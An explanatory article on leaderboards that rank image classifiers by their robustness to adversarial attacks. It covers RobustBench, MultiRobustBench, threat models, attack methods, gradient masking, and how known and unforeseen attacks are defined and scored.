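# Leaderboards for Robustness to Multiple and Unforeseen Attacks

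## Attacks, threat models and robustness leaderboards

A robustness leaderboard is a public ranking of machine-learning models by how often they still give the right answer after someone has deliberately altered their inputs. Most rank image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and most test every classifier against one kind of alteration at one strength. A smaller group, the multi-attack leaderboards, score each classifier against many kinds at many strengths, including kinds its makers did not prepare for. These rankings are meant to favor defenses that work against attacks in general over defenses that fit a single published test.

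The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. For example, a classifier might correctly label a photograph "frog" in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers in all. An attacker could change many of these numbers by amounts too small for a person to notice and cause the classifier to label the photograph "truck", which is an error because the picture still shows a frog.

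Classifiers without a defense fail almost completely under attack. The CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, the best-known robustness leaderboard, includes one ordinary network for comparison. This network labels 94.78% of the test pictures correctly before the attack and 0% after it.

### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no limits could replace the input image with a photograph of a truck. Any meaningful test therefore needs a *threat model*, which states what type of change the attacker may make to an input and how large it may be. The *attack type* is the family of allowed changes, such as bounded pixel noise, small warps or color shifts. The *attack strength*, usually written ε (epsilon), is the size limit within that family.

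Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, put this formally. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, a change $\delta$ succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $f(\cdot)_c$ is the score that the classifier gives to class $c$ and $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. Researchers try to choose $\Delta$ so that no change in it alters the true label. A frog under heavy enough noise is no longer recognizably a frog, and failing to recognize it would prove nothing.

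Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a *black-box* attack as one where the attacker typically sees only the model's outputs. RobustBench assumes white-box attacks, which are harder to defend against.

### Measuring the size of a change

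The most studied threat models allow any change to the pixel values whose overall size stays within ε. This size is measured by a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single number. For example, an attacker might change four values of the frog picture, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), by +0.03, −0.03, +0.01 and 0. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the amounts regardless of sign and gives 0.07. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared amounts, which is about 0.044. The $\ell_\infty$ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest single amount, here 0.03. Norms in this family are called $\ell_p$ norms.

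Most CIFAR-10 work that uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm sets the limit at 8/255. The denominator is 255 because image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. An attack may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, but none by more than 8, which is about 3% of the range.

These limits enclose differently shaped regions that only partly overlap, as the frog picture shows. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit but produces an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that RobustBench allows in its separate $\ell_2$ ranking. Changing only one value by 0.5 stays within the $\ell_2$ limit but is about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. So even though both changes are kinds of "small pixel noise", a defense against one isn't guaranteed to work against the other.

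### How an attack searches, and how a model learns to resist it

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. Ideally it would be the share for which no allowed change causes an error, but nobody can compute that exactly for large networks. Croce and colleagues point out that for $\ell_p$ limits the problem is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) even with a single-layer network. In practice, an attack searches for a change that causes an error. If it finds one, the model has failed on that picture. Otherwise, either the model is safe there or the search was too weak, and the result alone is not enough to determine which. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

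Attackers usually search with projected gradient descent (PGD). They compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the picture, which measures how much the loss changes when each of the picture's 3,072 numbers rises slightly. They then move every number a small step in the direction that increases the loss, bring any number that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and repeat this dozens of times.

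*Adversarial training* turns the same procedure into a defense. During training, the developers attack the training pictures and teach the model the correct labels for the attacked versions, so our classifier is trained on many subtly corrupted frogs labeled "frog". Nearly every strong RobustBench entry builds on this method, but it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended models in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ ranking with undefended ones. The defended models averaged 87.49% accuracy on clean pictures, against 99.50% for the best undefended model. Part of that gap comes from older or smaller architectures. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a closely related architecture, the mean loss was 7.59 percentage points.

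Some methods compute a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no allowed change to an image can alter the model's label. These bounds are usually far below the true value, so RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under attack. One entry allows a direct comparison because it was trained for provable robustness. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. However, it labels only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

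### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD follows gradients, so a defense can defeat it by making them uninformative. For example, a defense might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. The model's output is then flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Where the output is flat, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though a small change to the image may still cause a misclassification. This problem is called *gradient masking* (many papers write "gradient obfuscation"). The gradients fail to guide the attack, so the model looks more robust than it is.

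The remedy is an *adaptive attack*, one designed against a particular defense. Against the rounding step, the attacker can keep the real rounding when running the model forward but substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Adaptive attacks take expert time and have no fixed recipe, so they are hard to fit into a standardized ranking. Careful developers sometimes build one against their own defense. Wang did this for a classifier whose internal reference points jump abruptly with small input changes, attacking it through smoother substitute models, including the original classifier without the new component.

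### RobustBench

RobustBench is the standard *single-threat leaderboard*, a public ranking by robust accuracy under one attack type at one strength. Its best-known table ranks models on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of strength 8/255. Croce and colleagues maintain separate tables for other combinations, such as $\ell_2$ at 0.5, and accept only models that meet rules meant to exclude gradient masking.

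The score comes from AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of four attacks that needs no tuning by hand:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximizes cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which grows as the model gives the correct class a lower probability;
- the same search with a different loss, the "difference of logits ratio", which measures the correct class's lead over its rivals and does not change when a model multiplies all its output scores by a constant;
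- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that pushes the picture into a chosen wrong class;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses random search and no gradients at all, and so still has a chance where masking has blinded the other three.

The attacks run in sequence, each only on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed to break. In an example from the documentation of their software package, Croce and colleagues attack an adversarially trained model that labels 46 of 50 test pictures correctly. The cross-entropy attack breaks 19 of the 46 and leaves 27. The attack with the second loss breaks one more, which leaves 26 of 50, a robust accuracy of 52%. Plain PGD had given an estimate of 58% on the same pictures. Six points is a large difference when neighboring entries on the leaderboard are often less than one point apart, though 50 pictures is a tiny sample.

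Even the settings of AutoAttack affect the result. To save computing time, Wang dropped FAB, cut the number of search steps from 100 to 40 and tested on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. He estimated that the resulting scores were about half a point higher than the official ones.

On April 2, 2026, the leader of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ table was a large network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It was trained with 300 million synthetic images and labels 93.68% of pictures correctly when they are clean and 73.71% after the attack. The package documentation still listed the same leader and score in May 2026. The adversarially trained model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scores 44.04% after the attack, and the leader in late 2020 scored 65.87%. Robustness on this task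 has improved since 2018, but progress has slowed recently.

The runner-up shows why the table needs two columns for robustness. Amini and colleagues, in *MeanSparse* (2024), added an operation to the leading network that discards small variations in its internal features, and reported a new record of 75.28% under AutoAttack. Because the operation is flat wherever it discards something, it may mask gradients. An attack with BPDA lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the addition. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has established, so the entry is second. Bunzel sorted the same models by the AutoAttack column alone and names it the most robust. Another entry, a network with a differential-equation component, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when tested on adversarial examples made on the model it was based on.

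### What a single score leaves out

The 73.71% measures robustness to only one threat model, in which each pixel value can change by at most 8 steps out of 255. Many other changes to the frog image fall outside that limit. If the frog's outline shifts sideways by a single pixel, a person notices nothing, but values may jump by 100 steps wherever dark frog now covers pale background. A slightly yellower cast that lowers every blue value by 15 steps also exceeds the limit, as does ordinary pixel noise of up to 12 steps. A defense can move up the table without becoming more robust to any of these changes.

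Croce and colleagues call robustness to small $\ell_p$ changes necessary but not sufficient. Their package documentation compares models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network, which scores 0% on the $\ell_\infty$ table, labels 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models with robust accuracies between 49% and 60% label only 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is not an attack, since nobody chooses it to fool a particular model, and according to the same documentation, adversarial training does help on average across the full set of such corruptions. The documentation also cites work in which $\ell_p$ training improved robustness to changes that were absent from training. The protection therefore extends unevenly to other changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ score does not indicate which ones it covers.

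There is still a decent argument for RobustBench's narrow design, which tests models under the threat model their developers trained for and so checks what the developers claimed. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini criticized an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for departing from this practice and for averaging over attacks instead of taking the worst case. But a real attacker has no reason to keep to that threat model, so for someone who plans to deploy the classifier, the untested changes matter as much as the tested one.

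Researchers had been building defenses against several attack types for some years, but the defenses were hard to compare. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) point out in *MultiRobustBench* that each paper used its own small set of attacks and strengths, and some used their own summary scores. There was no common scale for comparing a defense that did well against three kinds of pixel noise in one paper with one that did well against warps in another.

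Dai and colleagues' leaderboard, MultiRobustBench, scores 16 defended models against nine attack types, including pixel noise, warps and color changes, at 20 strengths each. For each of these 180 attacks, it compares a model's robust accuracy with an estimate of the highest accuracy any model can reach on that attack. It then combines the comparisons into a ranking.

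## Known, partly known and unknown attacks

A model's score over 180 attacks is hard to interpret without knowing which of them its developers prepared for. Resistance to warped pictures is unsurprising if they trained the model on warps, but it is evidence of a general defense if they trained it only on pixel noise. Dai and colleagues make this distinction precise by describing the test as a game between a defender and an attacker, with a rule about what the defender may know.

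### The game

Each attack in the game is a *perturbation function*. It takes a picture $x$, its correct label $y$ and a model $h$, and returns the allowed version of the picture on which the model does worst:

$$P_C(x,y,h)=\arg\max_{x'\in C(x)} \ell(h(x'),y).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of allowed versions, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. Each attack type has a separate perturbation function at each strength, so $\ell_2$ noise limited to 0.50 and $\ell_2$ noise limited to 0.51 are different attacks.

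The game has three steps:

1. The environment, which stands for everything outside the defender's control, fixes the *attack set* $K$, the *knowledge set* $K_{\text{learner}}$ and a threshold $\gamma$. The attack set contains every attack that can occur at test time, and it may be infinite. The knowledge set contains the attacks whose details the defender may use.
2. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ and runs it on the training pictures and the knowledge set, which gives a model $h=\mathcal{A}(D_{\text{train}},K_{\text{learner}})$.
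3. The defender wins if the model's error over the whole attack set is close enough to the lowest error that any model $h^*$ of the permitted kind could reach:

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}_{\text{multi}}(h;K)}{\min_{h^*}\mathrm{err}_{\text{multi}}(h^*;K)}\le\gamma.$$

The defender wins if its model's error rate on attacked pictures is at most $\gamma$ times that of the best possible model. Otherwise the attacker wins. For example, if the best possible model misclassifies 40% of attacked pictures and $\gamma$ is 1.25, the defender wins if its own model misclassifies at most 50%.

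Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give a good reason to compare a model's error with the best achievable error rather than with zero. In their two-class task, every input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists small $\ell_\infty$ changes, because they can't flip that feature, but an $\ell_1$ attacker can flip it by using its whole budget there. A classifier that adds up the weak features resists the $\ell_1$ attacker but fails when an $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts all of them slightly at once. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can get its average error over the two attacks below 50%, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer. No defense could therefore meet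 a target of 20% error on this task. The conflict was milder on real images, where training on several attacks usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training on each attack alone.

### Three ways to combine the errors

A model has a separate error on each attack, and Dai and colleagues give three ways to turn these into the quantity in the winning condition:

- The *expected error* is the average over attacks, weighted by how often the attacker uses each one: $\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{P}(K)}\,\mathrm{err}(h;P)$. The defender has to know or assume these frequencies.
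- The *maximum error* is the error on the single most damaging attack: $\max_{P\in K}\mathrm{err}(h;P)$.
- The third form keeps one value per attack. The threshold $\gamma$ then becomes a list too, and the defender must meet every threshold on it. A looser threshold for one attack states how much robustness to it the defender may trade away.

Whether the defender wins can depend on the choice between expected error, maximum error and a separate value for each attack. Suppose a model misclassifies 40% of pictures under pixel noise, 80% under warps and 30% under color shifts, and $\gamma$ is 1.3. If the attacks are equally frequent, the expected error is 50%. If the best achievable expected error is 40%, the ratio is 1.25, which is below $\gamma$, so the defender wins. The maximum error is 80%, so the defender loses if the best achievable maximum is 55%, because the ratio is then 1.45. With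 a separate value for each attack, the outcome probably depends on the threshold for warps.

The maximum error is easy to confuse with the *union error*, which counts a picture as an error if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If noise causes errors on 40 pictures out of 100 and warps cause errors on 40 others, the maximum error is 40% but the union error is 80%. Tramèr and Boneh consider the union error the more natural measure for security, and *RAMP* (2024), a later paper on training against several norms, uses the corresponding union accuracy as its main metric. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi trained a network on four attack types at once. It labeled at least 20.3% of pictures correctly under each attack alone, but only 14.7% when any of the four could be used against each picture.

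### Full, partial and no knowledge

**Full knowledge** means that $K_{\text{learner}}=K$, so the defender can train on exactly the attacks used in the test. The usual example is training on a union of norms. For each training picture, the defender runs several attacks, such as $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, and gets an altered version from each. Tramèr and Boneh propose a "max" strategy, which trains on the version with the highest loss, and an "avg" strategy, which trains on the average loss over all versions. Both multiply the computation needed to generate attacks by the number of attack types.

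Other researchers changed this method. Madaan, Shin and Hwang pick one attack type at random for each picture and penalize the model for making different predictions on clean, attacked and noisy versions of it. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) treats the random choice as another way of minimizing the same average loss. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) replace the separate searches with a single search that tries a move under each norm at every step and keeps the move that raises the loss most.

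**Partial knowledge** means that the two sets differ but share at least one attack. Dai and colleagues consider this the most realistic setting for image classification, since attackers can keep using today's attacks and will also invent new ones. Their main example is perceptual adversarial training (PAT), the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. It limits how different an altered picture may look, using a distance called LPIPS as a stand-in for human judgment. To compute LPIPS, one passes both pictures through a neural network, collects the network's normalized internal activations into a long list $\phi(x)$ for each picture, and measures the straight-line distance between the lists:

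$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

In a study with online participants, the attacks' average LPIPS distances, computed with the older image classifier AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed each attack.

PAT then works like ordinary adversarial training, with LPIPS in place of a pixel norm. The attack searches for a picture that raises the model's loss, with a penalty for any distance beyond the limit. The penalty's weight grows from 1 to 10 during the search. To save time, Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the final step that would bring the picture back within the limit, so some training pictures exceed it.

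Dai and colleagues also put their earlier method, variation regularization, in this group. It adds a penalty when two attacked versions of one picture produce different output scores. Developers can combine it with PAT or ordinary adversarial training.

**No knowledge** means that the sets share no attack, as when a defender prepares for invisible noise and the attacker puts a visible patch on the picture. Dai and colleagues place only one defense here, manifold regularization. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, train on clean pictures with the usual loss and add penalties that make the network behave similarly at nearby points. For each picture $x$, they draw a random change $\rho$, without searching for a harmful one, that moves every pixel value up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. They then penalize differences between $x+\rho$ and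 $x-\rho$ in the network's outputs and in which internal units are active.

The label "no knowledge" seems too strong here. Jin and Rinard train without an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but they raise $\epsilon$ to 8/255 during training, so their random points are corners of the same $\ell_\infty$ region in which they later test the model. Their results against $\ell_2$ noise and against attacks that move brightness between pixels are better evidence of resistance to unknown attacks.

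### The same model in two settings

These labels describe a model together with a test, so a defense can't be "robust to unforeseen attacks" by itself. For example, Madaan, Shin and Hwang tested their networks on the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attack types they had trained on, which Dai and colleagues class as full knowledge. MultiRobustBench also tests this kind of network on six other attack types, including warps, color shifts and attacks on the compressed form of the picture. Its $\ell_\infty$ noise reaches 0.1, more than three times the training limit. On this benchmark, the network is classed as partial knowledge, even with the same weights. So are the other three union-trained entries. None of the 16 models is classed as full knowledge, because none was trained on all the attacks.

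An attacker can have the same effect by combining known types of attack. Tramèr and Boneh studied attacks that use part of the budget for noise and the rest for a small rotation. The knowledge set may include both types but not their combination. They found that mixing $\ell_\infty$ noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy further than letting the attacker choose one or the other, so a defender who fully knew the two separate attacks could still be vulnerable to the mixture.

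### Hard cases

Dai and colleagues raise a hard case in which a defender knows $\ell_2$ noise up to 0.50 and meets $\ell_2$ noise up to 0.51. Strictly, the stronger attack is unforeseen, but surviving it would hardly show that a defense is general. Volume gives an absurd measure of how much of the stronger attack the defender already knew. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.51 has more than $10^{26}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 0.50, so almost everything the stronger attack allows would count as new. Dai and colleagues keep the strict definition and use a separate measure, the stability constant, for how sharply accuracy changes near a known attack.

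A defender may also know the limit on perturbations but not the method an attacker uses to search within it. A perturbation function returns the exact worst case, which developers can only approximate. Tramèr and Boneh trained a classifier of handwritten digits on gradient-based $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the defender nominally had full knowledge of all three threat models. The classifier appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that use no gradients, because training had caused it to mask gradients.

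Perceptual training may already cover some attacks that are listed separately, since many altered pictures satisfy both an LPIPS limit and an $\ell_2$ limit. Laidlaw and colleagues report that nearly all pictures vulnerable to $\ell_2$ noise or warps were also vulnerable to their perceptual attack. This is weak evidence of overlap, because that attack succeeded on nearly every picture, leaving even their most robust model with 2.4% accuracy on the same dataset. Their distance measurements are more informative. On CIFAR-10, the pictures produced by their four test attacks had an average LPIPS distance of 1.13 from the originals, close to the training limit of 1. PAT's success against these attacks therefore seems to come more from training on a wide range of changes than from generalizing to unfamiliar ones. This is still useful, since the defender did not have to list the attacks.

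The same measurements affected the training. When Laidlaw and colleagues calculated LPIPS with the network they were training instead of AlexNet, the average distance was only 0.88, so they set the training limit at 0.5 for that version and at 1 for the AlexNet version. Lowering the AlexNet limit to 0.7 cut accuracy against the union of the four attacks from 27.8% to 16.7%. Laidlaw and colleagues had used information about these attacks, although they had trained on none of them.

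A leaderboard makes this kind of leak easy. A developer could train ten networks on $\ell_2$ noise with different settings, run all the listed attacks on each and submit the best. Dai and colleagues' definition restricts the information used for *model selection*, and their slides mention queries to an attack as one way of getting such information. So this developer has full knowledge, even though the networks were trained only on $\ell_2$ noise. Choosing once among ten networks gives at most 3.3 bits of information, a much smaller advantage than training on thousands of warped pictures. But the definition has no intermediate grade for it, and the information adds up over repeated rounds of tuning.

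The definition is least clear about a defense designed after reading the attack list. Suppose the designer learns that warps are the hardest attacks for existing models and invents a layer that ignores small shifts, without running a warp attack. The formula $\mathcal{A}(D_{\text{train}},K_{\text{learner}})$ limits what the algorithm receives, but not why the defender chose that algorithm. Under a literal reading, the designer may still have partial knowledge, but it would be odd to call warps unforeseen.

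This problem is older than the leaderboard. Laidlaw and Feizi published the color-shift attack ReColor in 2019, a year before they and Singla tested PAT against it as an unseen attack. "Held out of training" would describe such attacks better than "unforeseen". Whether entrants may also train on the listed attacks depends on the leaderboard's rules.

### The "% Attacks Seen" column

The "% Attacks Seen" column in MultiRobustBench summarizes each entry's knowledge of the attacks. The denominator is 181, which is the 180 attacks plus one condition with no attack. The numerator follows from Dai and colleagues' definition of the knowledge set for the stability constant. They count the no-attack condition and every tested strength up to the one used in training.

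For example, the leaderboard tests $\ell_2$ noise in steps of 0.125. A model trained at 0.5 has therefore seen four strengths (0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5) plus the no-attack condition, which makes 5 of 181. The same count reproduces all four values that appear among the top three entries of the two rankings:

| Attacks used in training | Conditions counted as seen | Share of 181 |
|---|---|---|
| None (manifold regularization) | 1 without attack | 0.55% |
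| $\ell_2$ at 0.5 | 1 without attack + 4 | 5/181 = 2.76% |
| $\ell_1$ at 2000/255, $\ell_2$ at 128/255, $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 | 1 without attack + 5 + 4 + 6 | 16/181 = 8.84% |
| LPIPS at 1 | 1 without attack + 20 | 21/181 = 11.60% |

The percentages depend heavily on which strengths are tested. Perceptual training covers more "attacks" than training on three norms, although it uses only one attack type, because the leaderboard's LPIPS strengths stop at 0.5 and training at 1 covers all 20 of them. Training at 0.5 would give the same 11.60%. An $\ell_2$ model trained at 0.6 would get the same 2.76% as one trained at 0.5, since the next tested strength is 0.625.

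The column also doesn't measure how closely a training attack resembles the others. It doesn't count warps or $\ell_2$ noise as seen by the perceptual model, even where the model's training pictures could have come from either, and it doesn't count manifold regularization's random $\ell_\infty$ changes. Tuning a defense on leaderboard results or designing it around the published list wouldn't change the number either. A low percentage therefore shows that few of the scored attacks appeared in training, but not that the developers knew little about the rest.

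## Which attacks the leaderboards cover

The 180 attacks in that count come from nine attack types, each at 20 strengths. Dai and colleagues spaced the strengths evenly, so the lowest strength of each type equals the step from one strength to the next.

| Attack type | What it changes in the picture | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Pixel values, with a limit on the total change | 1.5 to 30 |
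| $\ell_2$ | Pixel values, with a limit on straight-line distance | 0.125 to 2.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Pixel values, with a limit on each single value | 0.005 to 0.1 |
| $\ell_1$ JPEG | The numbers that describe the picture in compressed form, with a limit on the total change | 1 to 20 |
| $\ell_\infty$ JPEG | The same numbers, with a limit on each one | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Elastic | Pixel positions, in smooth waves | 0.05 to 1 |
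| StAdv | Pixel positions, with a separate small shift for each pixel | 0.005 to 0.1 |
| ReColor | Colors, by a rule that turns old colors into new ones | 0.005 to 0.1 |
| LPIPS | Anything, within a limit on how different the picture looks to a neural network | 0.025 to 0.5 |

The strengths are in different units, so equal numbers don't mean equally large changes. An $\ell_1$ attack of strength 30 could turn ten black pixels white and leave the rest of the picture alone, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack of strength 0.1 could shift every value in the picture by about 25 steps.

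The elastic and JPEG attacks come from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the ImageNet-UA benchmark. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a weighted sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. A JPEG attack changes the weights and turns the result back into pixels. Changing one weight adds a faint ripple to a whole block, which looks quite different from ordinary pixel noise.

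For LPIPS, Dai and colleagues run two searches. One brings the picture back within the limit after each step, while the other adds a penalty for exceeding it. A picture counts as misclassified if either search succeeds.

Coverage can mean which types of change a list of attacks includes, how strong the changes get, or how thoroughly the attacks search for a harmful change within each limit. MultiRobustBench does better on some of these than on others.

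### How a warp attack and a color attack work

StAdv gives every pixel a small displacement, sideways and up or down. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that makes 2,048 numbers, which form a *flow field* $f$. The attack looks for the flow field that minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(x,f)+\tau\,\ell_{\text{flow}}(f).$$

The first term falls as the classifier gets closer to making an error. The second grows when neighboring pixels move in different directions, which would visibly distort the picture. At each step, the attack computes how the sum would change with each displacement, then adjusts all the displacements together.

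The attack sets each pixel of the warped image to the value at a shifted position in the original, blending neighboring values when that position falls between pixels. Suppose a background pixel of brightness 200 lies next to a frog pixel of brightness 40. If the background pixel takes its value from half a pixel toward the frog, its brightness drops to 120. This change of 80 steps is ten times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit.

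The weight $\tau$ sets how much smoothness matters. Dai and colleagues use $\tau=0.0025/\varepsilon$, so the weight falls from 0.5 at the lowest strength to 0.025 at the highest. The strongest StAdv attacks can therefore move pixels farther and less smoothly.

The elastic attack starts from a rough field of displacements, each within ε, and blurs this field before warping the picture. The blur makes neighboring pixels move together without a penalty term for smoothness.

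ReColor minimizes the same kind of sum, but $f$ is a function from colors to colors. For example, it might turn one shade of green slightly yellower wherever it occurs in the picture. The attack adjusts the function until the classifier makes an error, with a penalty that keeps the color changes of neighboring pixels similar. Unlike an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it can't recolor single pixels at will.

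### The search for the smallest successful change

Testing a picture against each of 180 attacks would take 180 rounds of searching. Dai and colleagues avoid most of these by using binary search to find the lowest strength of each attack type at which the model misclassifies the picture.

Suppose the frog picture is first misclassified when the $\ell_\infty$ noise reaches a strength of 0.035. The evaluation might start in the middle of the range, at 0.05, where the attack succeeds. The attack then fails at 0.025, succeeds at 0.035, and fails at 0.03. After these four rounds, the picture counts as correctly classified at the six strengths up to 0.03 and as misclassified at the other 14. Each picture needs at most five rounds per attack type, for a total of at most 45 instead of 180.

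This shortcut assumes that an attack that succeeds at one strength would also succeed at every higher one. This would hold for a perfect search, since a higher limit allows every change that a lower limit allows, but real searches sometimes miss harmful changes. If the round at 0.05 misses one, the picture counts as safe at all ten strengths up to 0.05, even if a round at 0.04 would have found one. These mistakes make models look more robust than they are, but they are probably rare when the search is strong.

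### How thorough the searches are

For the three pixel norms, Dai and colleagues run only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, to save time. They keep FAB and the version of PGD that uses the difference of logits ratio. They leave out Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and the version of PGD that uses cross-entropy. They don't report how much the scores would change with all four.

Dropping the cross-entropy search probably matters little, because the remaining PGD search looks for the same changes with a different loss. Dropping Square Attack is riskier, because all the other attacks on the list follow gradients and would not expose a model whose gradients are misleading. Only gradient-free attacks revealed the weakness of Tramèr and Boneh's union-trained digit classifier. The same problem could plausibly affect MultiRobustBench, which has entries from four kinds of union training, although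 the digit result may not carry over to CIFAR-10.

Dai and colleagues accept only models with nonzero gradients and no randomness, which rules out the crudest forms of gradient masking. The digit classifier would probably still have qualified, because its masking came from training rather than from an unusual component.

Dai and colleagues test the other attack types less thoroughly than the norms. StAdv and ReColor each run one search of 20 steps, and the LPIPS searches run for 40. For the elastic and JPEG attacks, they use the default settings of Kang and colleagues, who ran 200 steps in their own evaluation but got nearly the same results with 50. Kang and colleagues also aimed each attack at one randomly chosen wrong class. Such an attack is easier to resist than one that may cause any error, because if the target is "truck", making the model label a frog "deer" doesn't count as a success.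 If MultiRobustBench inherited this setting, its elastic and JPEG results somewhat overstate the models' absolute robustness.

### How strong the attacks get

A leaderboard that tests each attack at many strengths can reveal weaknesses that a single strength might miss. Kang and colleagues trained a network on $\ell_2$ noise, then attacked it with elastic warps of increasing size. The network seemed well defended against small warps, but larger ones showed that its robustness to noise had not carried over.

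MultiRobustBench's 20 strengths per type are far more than the single strength in most papers. But the ranges are not equally demanding, as the results of Kang and colleagues show. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they measured the accuracy of networks that they had trained on that same attack. These specialists indicate how hard the attack is even for a prepared defender:

| Attack type | Highest strength on MultiRobustBench | Specialists' accuracy at nearby strengths |
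|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 25.5/255 | 46.5% at 16/255, 23.1% at 32/255 |
| Elastic | 1 | 58.2% at 1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ JPEG | 0.2 | 83.1% at 0.125, 78.6% at 0.25 |

The $\ell_\infty$ range therefore extends to noise that defeats most specialists, while the $\ell_\infty$ JPEG range stops at a strength where specialists still label about four in five images correctly. Kang and colleagues tested elastic warps up to 8 and JPEG changes up to 1. The comparison is rough because they used a different network and attacks aimed at random classes, but those differences apply to all three rows.

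They chose their own strengths to avoid this imbalance. For each attack, they started at a strength that barely affects a specialist and kept doubling it until the attack became severe. From these they picked six strengths at which the specialists' accuracies were closest to those for six strengths of $\ell_\infty$ noise. Dai and colleagues instead correct for difficulty afterwards, by comparing each model with a specialist at every strength. This correction can make an easy attack count fairly, but it can't show how a model would perform against attacks stronger than those tested.

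### What counts most in the average

The average ranking weights all 181 tested conditions equally. Each attack type accounts for 20 of them, or 11% of the score.

This weighting favors norm limits. Five of the nine attack types are norm limits, three on pixel values and two on JPEG values, and together they make up 100/181 of the score, or 55%. The two warp attacks make up 22%, ReColor and LPIPS 11% each, and performance on clean pictures about half a percent. If a developer raises a model's results on all five norm types by 10 points, its average rises by 5.5 points. The same improvement on both warps adds 2.2 points. A model that matched the specialists everywhere else but failed on every warped picture would still score 77.9 out of 100, while the leading entry in Dai and colleagues' paper scores 67.76.

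The weights matter more if the norm types partly measure the same ability, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019, revised 2023), who rebuilt ImageNet-UA with new attacks, give some evidence that they do. They compared ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training on $\ell_2$ noise raised accuracy under the JPEG attack from 0% to 39.7%, but under elastic warps only from 4.4% to 11.9%. A developer who trains on $\ell_2$ noise may therefore gain on several of MultiRobustBench's norm types at once. The overlap isn't complete, since training on $\ell_\infty$ noise raised JPEG accuracy only to 6.9%.

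In the game between defender and attacker, equal weights mean that the attacker uses each attack equally often, so more than half of all attacks are some form of bounded noise. Dai and colleagues assume these frequencies and offer no measurements of real attackers. Nobody has good data on how often real attackers use each attack, so any other weights would also be a guess. Visitors to the site can recompute the scores for selected attack types, such as warps alone, but the official ranks don't change. The worst-case ranking needs no weights because it uses only each model's poorest result.

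### Attack types outside the ranking

The site can also display results for nine other attack types, which don't affect the ranks. Six of them apply one simple rule to the whole picture. Four of these change its hue, saturation, brightness or contrast, and the other two distort its geometry. *Affine* warps move, rotate, stretch or slant the picture, and *perspective* warps can also make it look as if seen from an angle. Dai and colleagues leave these six out of the ranking because they found them much weaker than StAdv and ReColor. This is plausible because an affine attack has only six numbers to adjust and a hue attack has one, while a StAdv flow field has 2,048.

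The remaining three attacks are snow, fog and Gabor noise, which lays a wavy texture over the picture. They are left out because they don't suit CIFAR-10, not because they are weak. Kang and colleagues designed them for larger pictures and calibrated only their norm, JPEG and elastic attacks for CIFAR-10.

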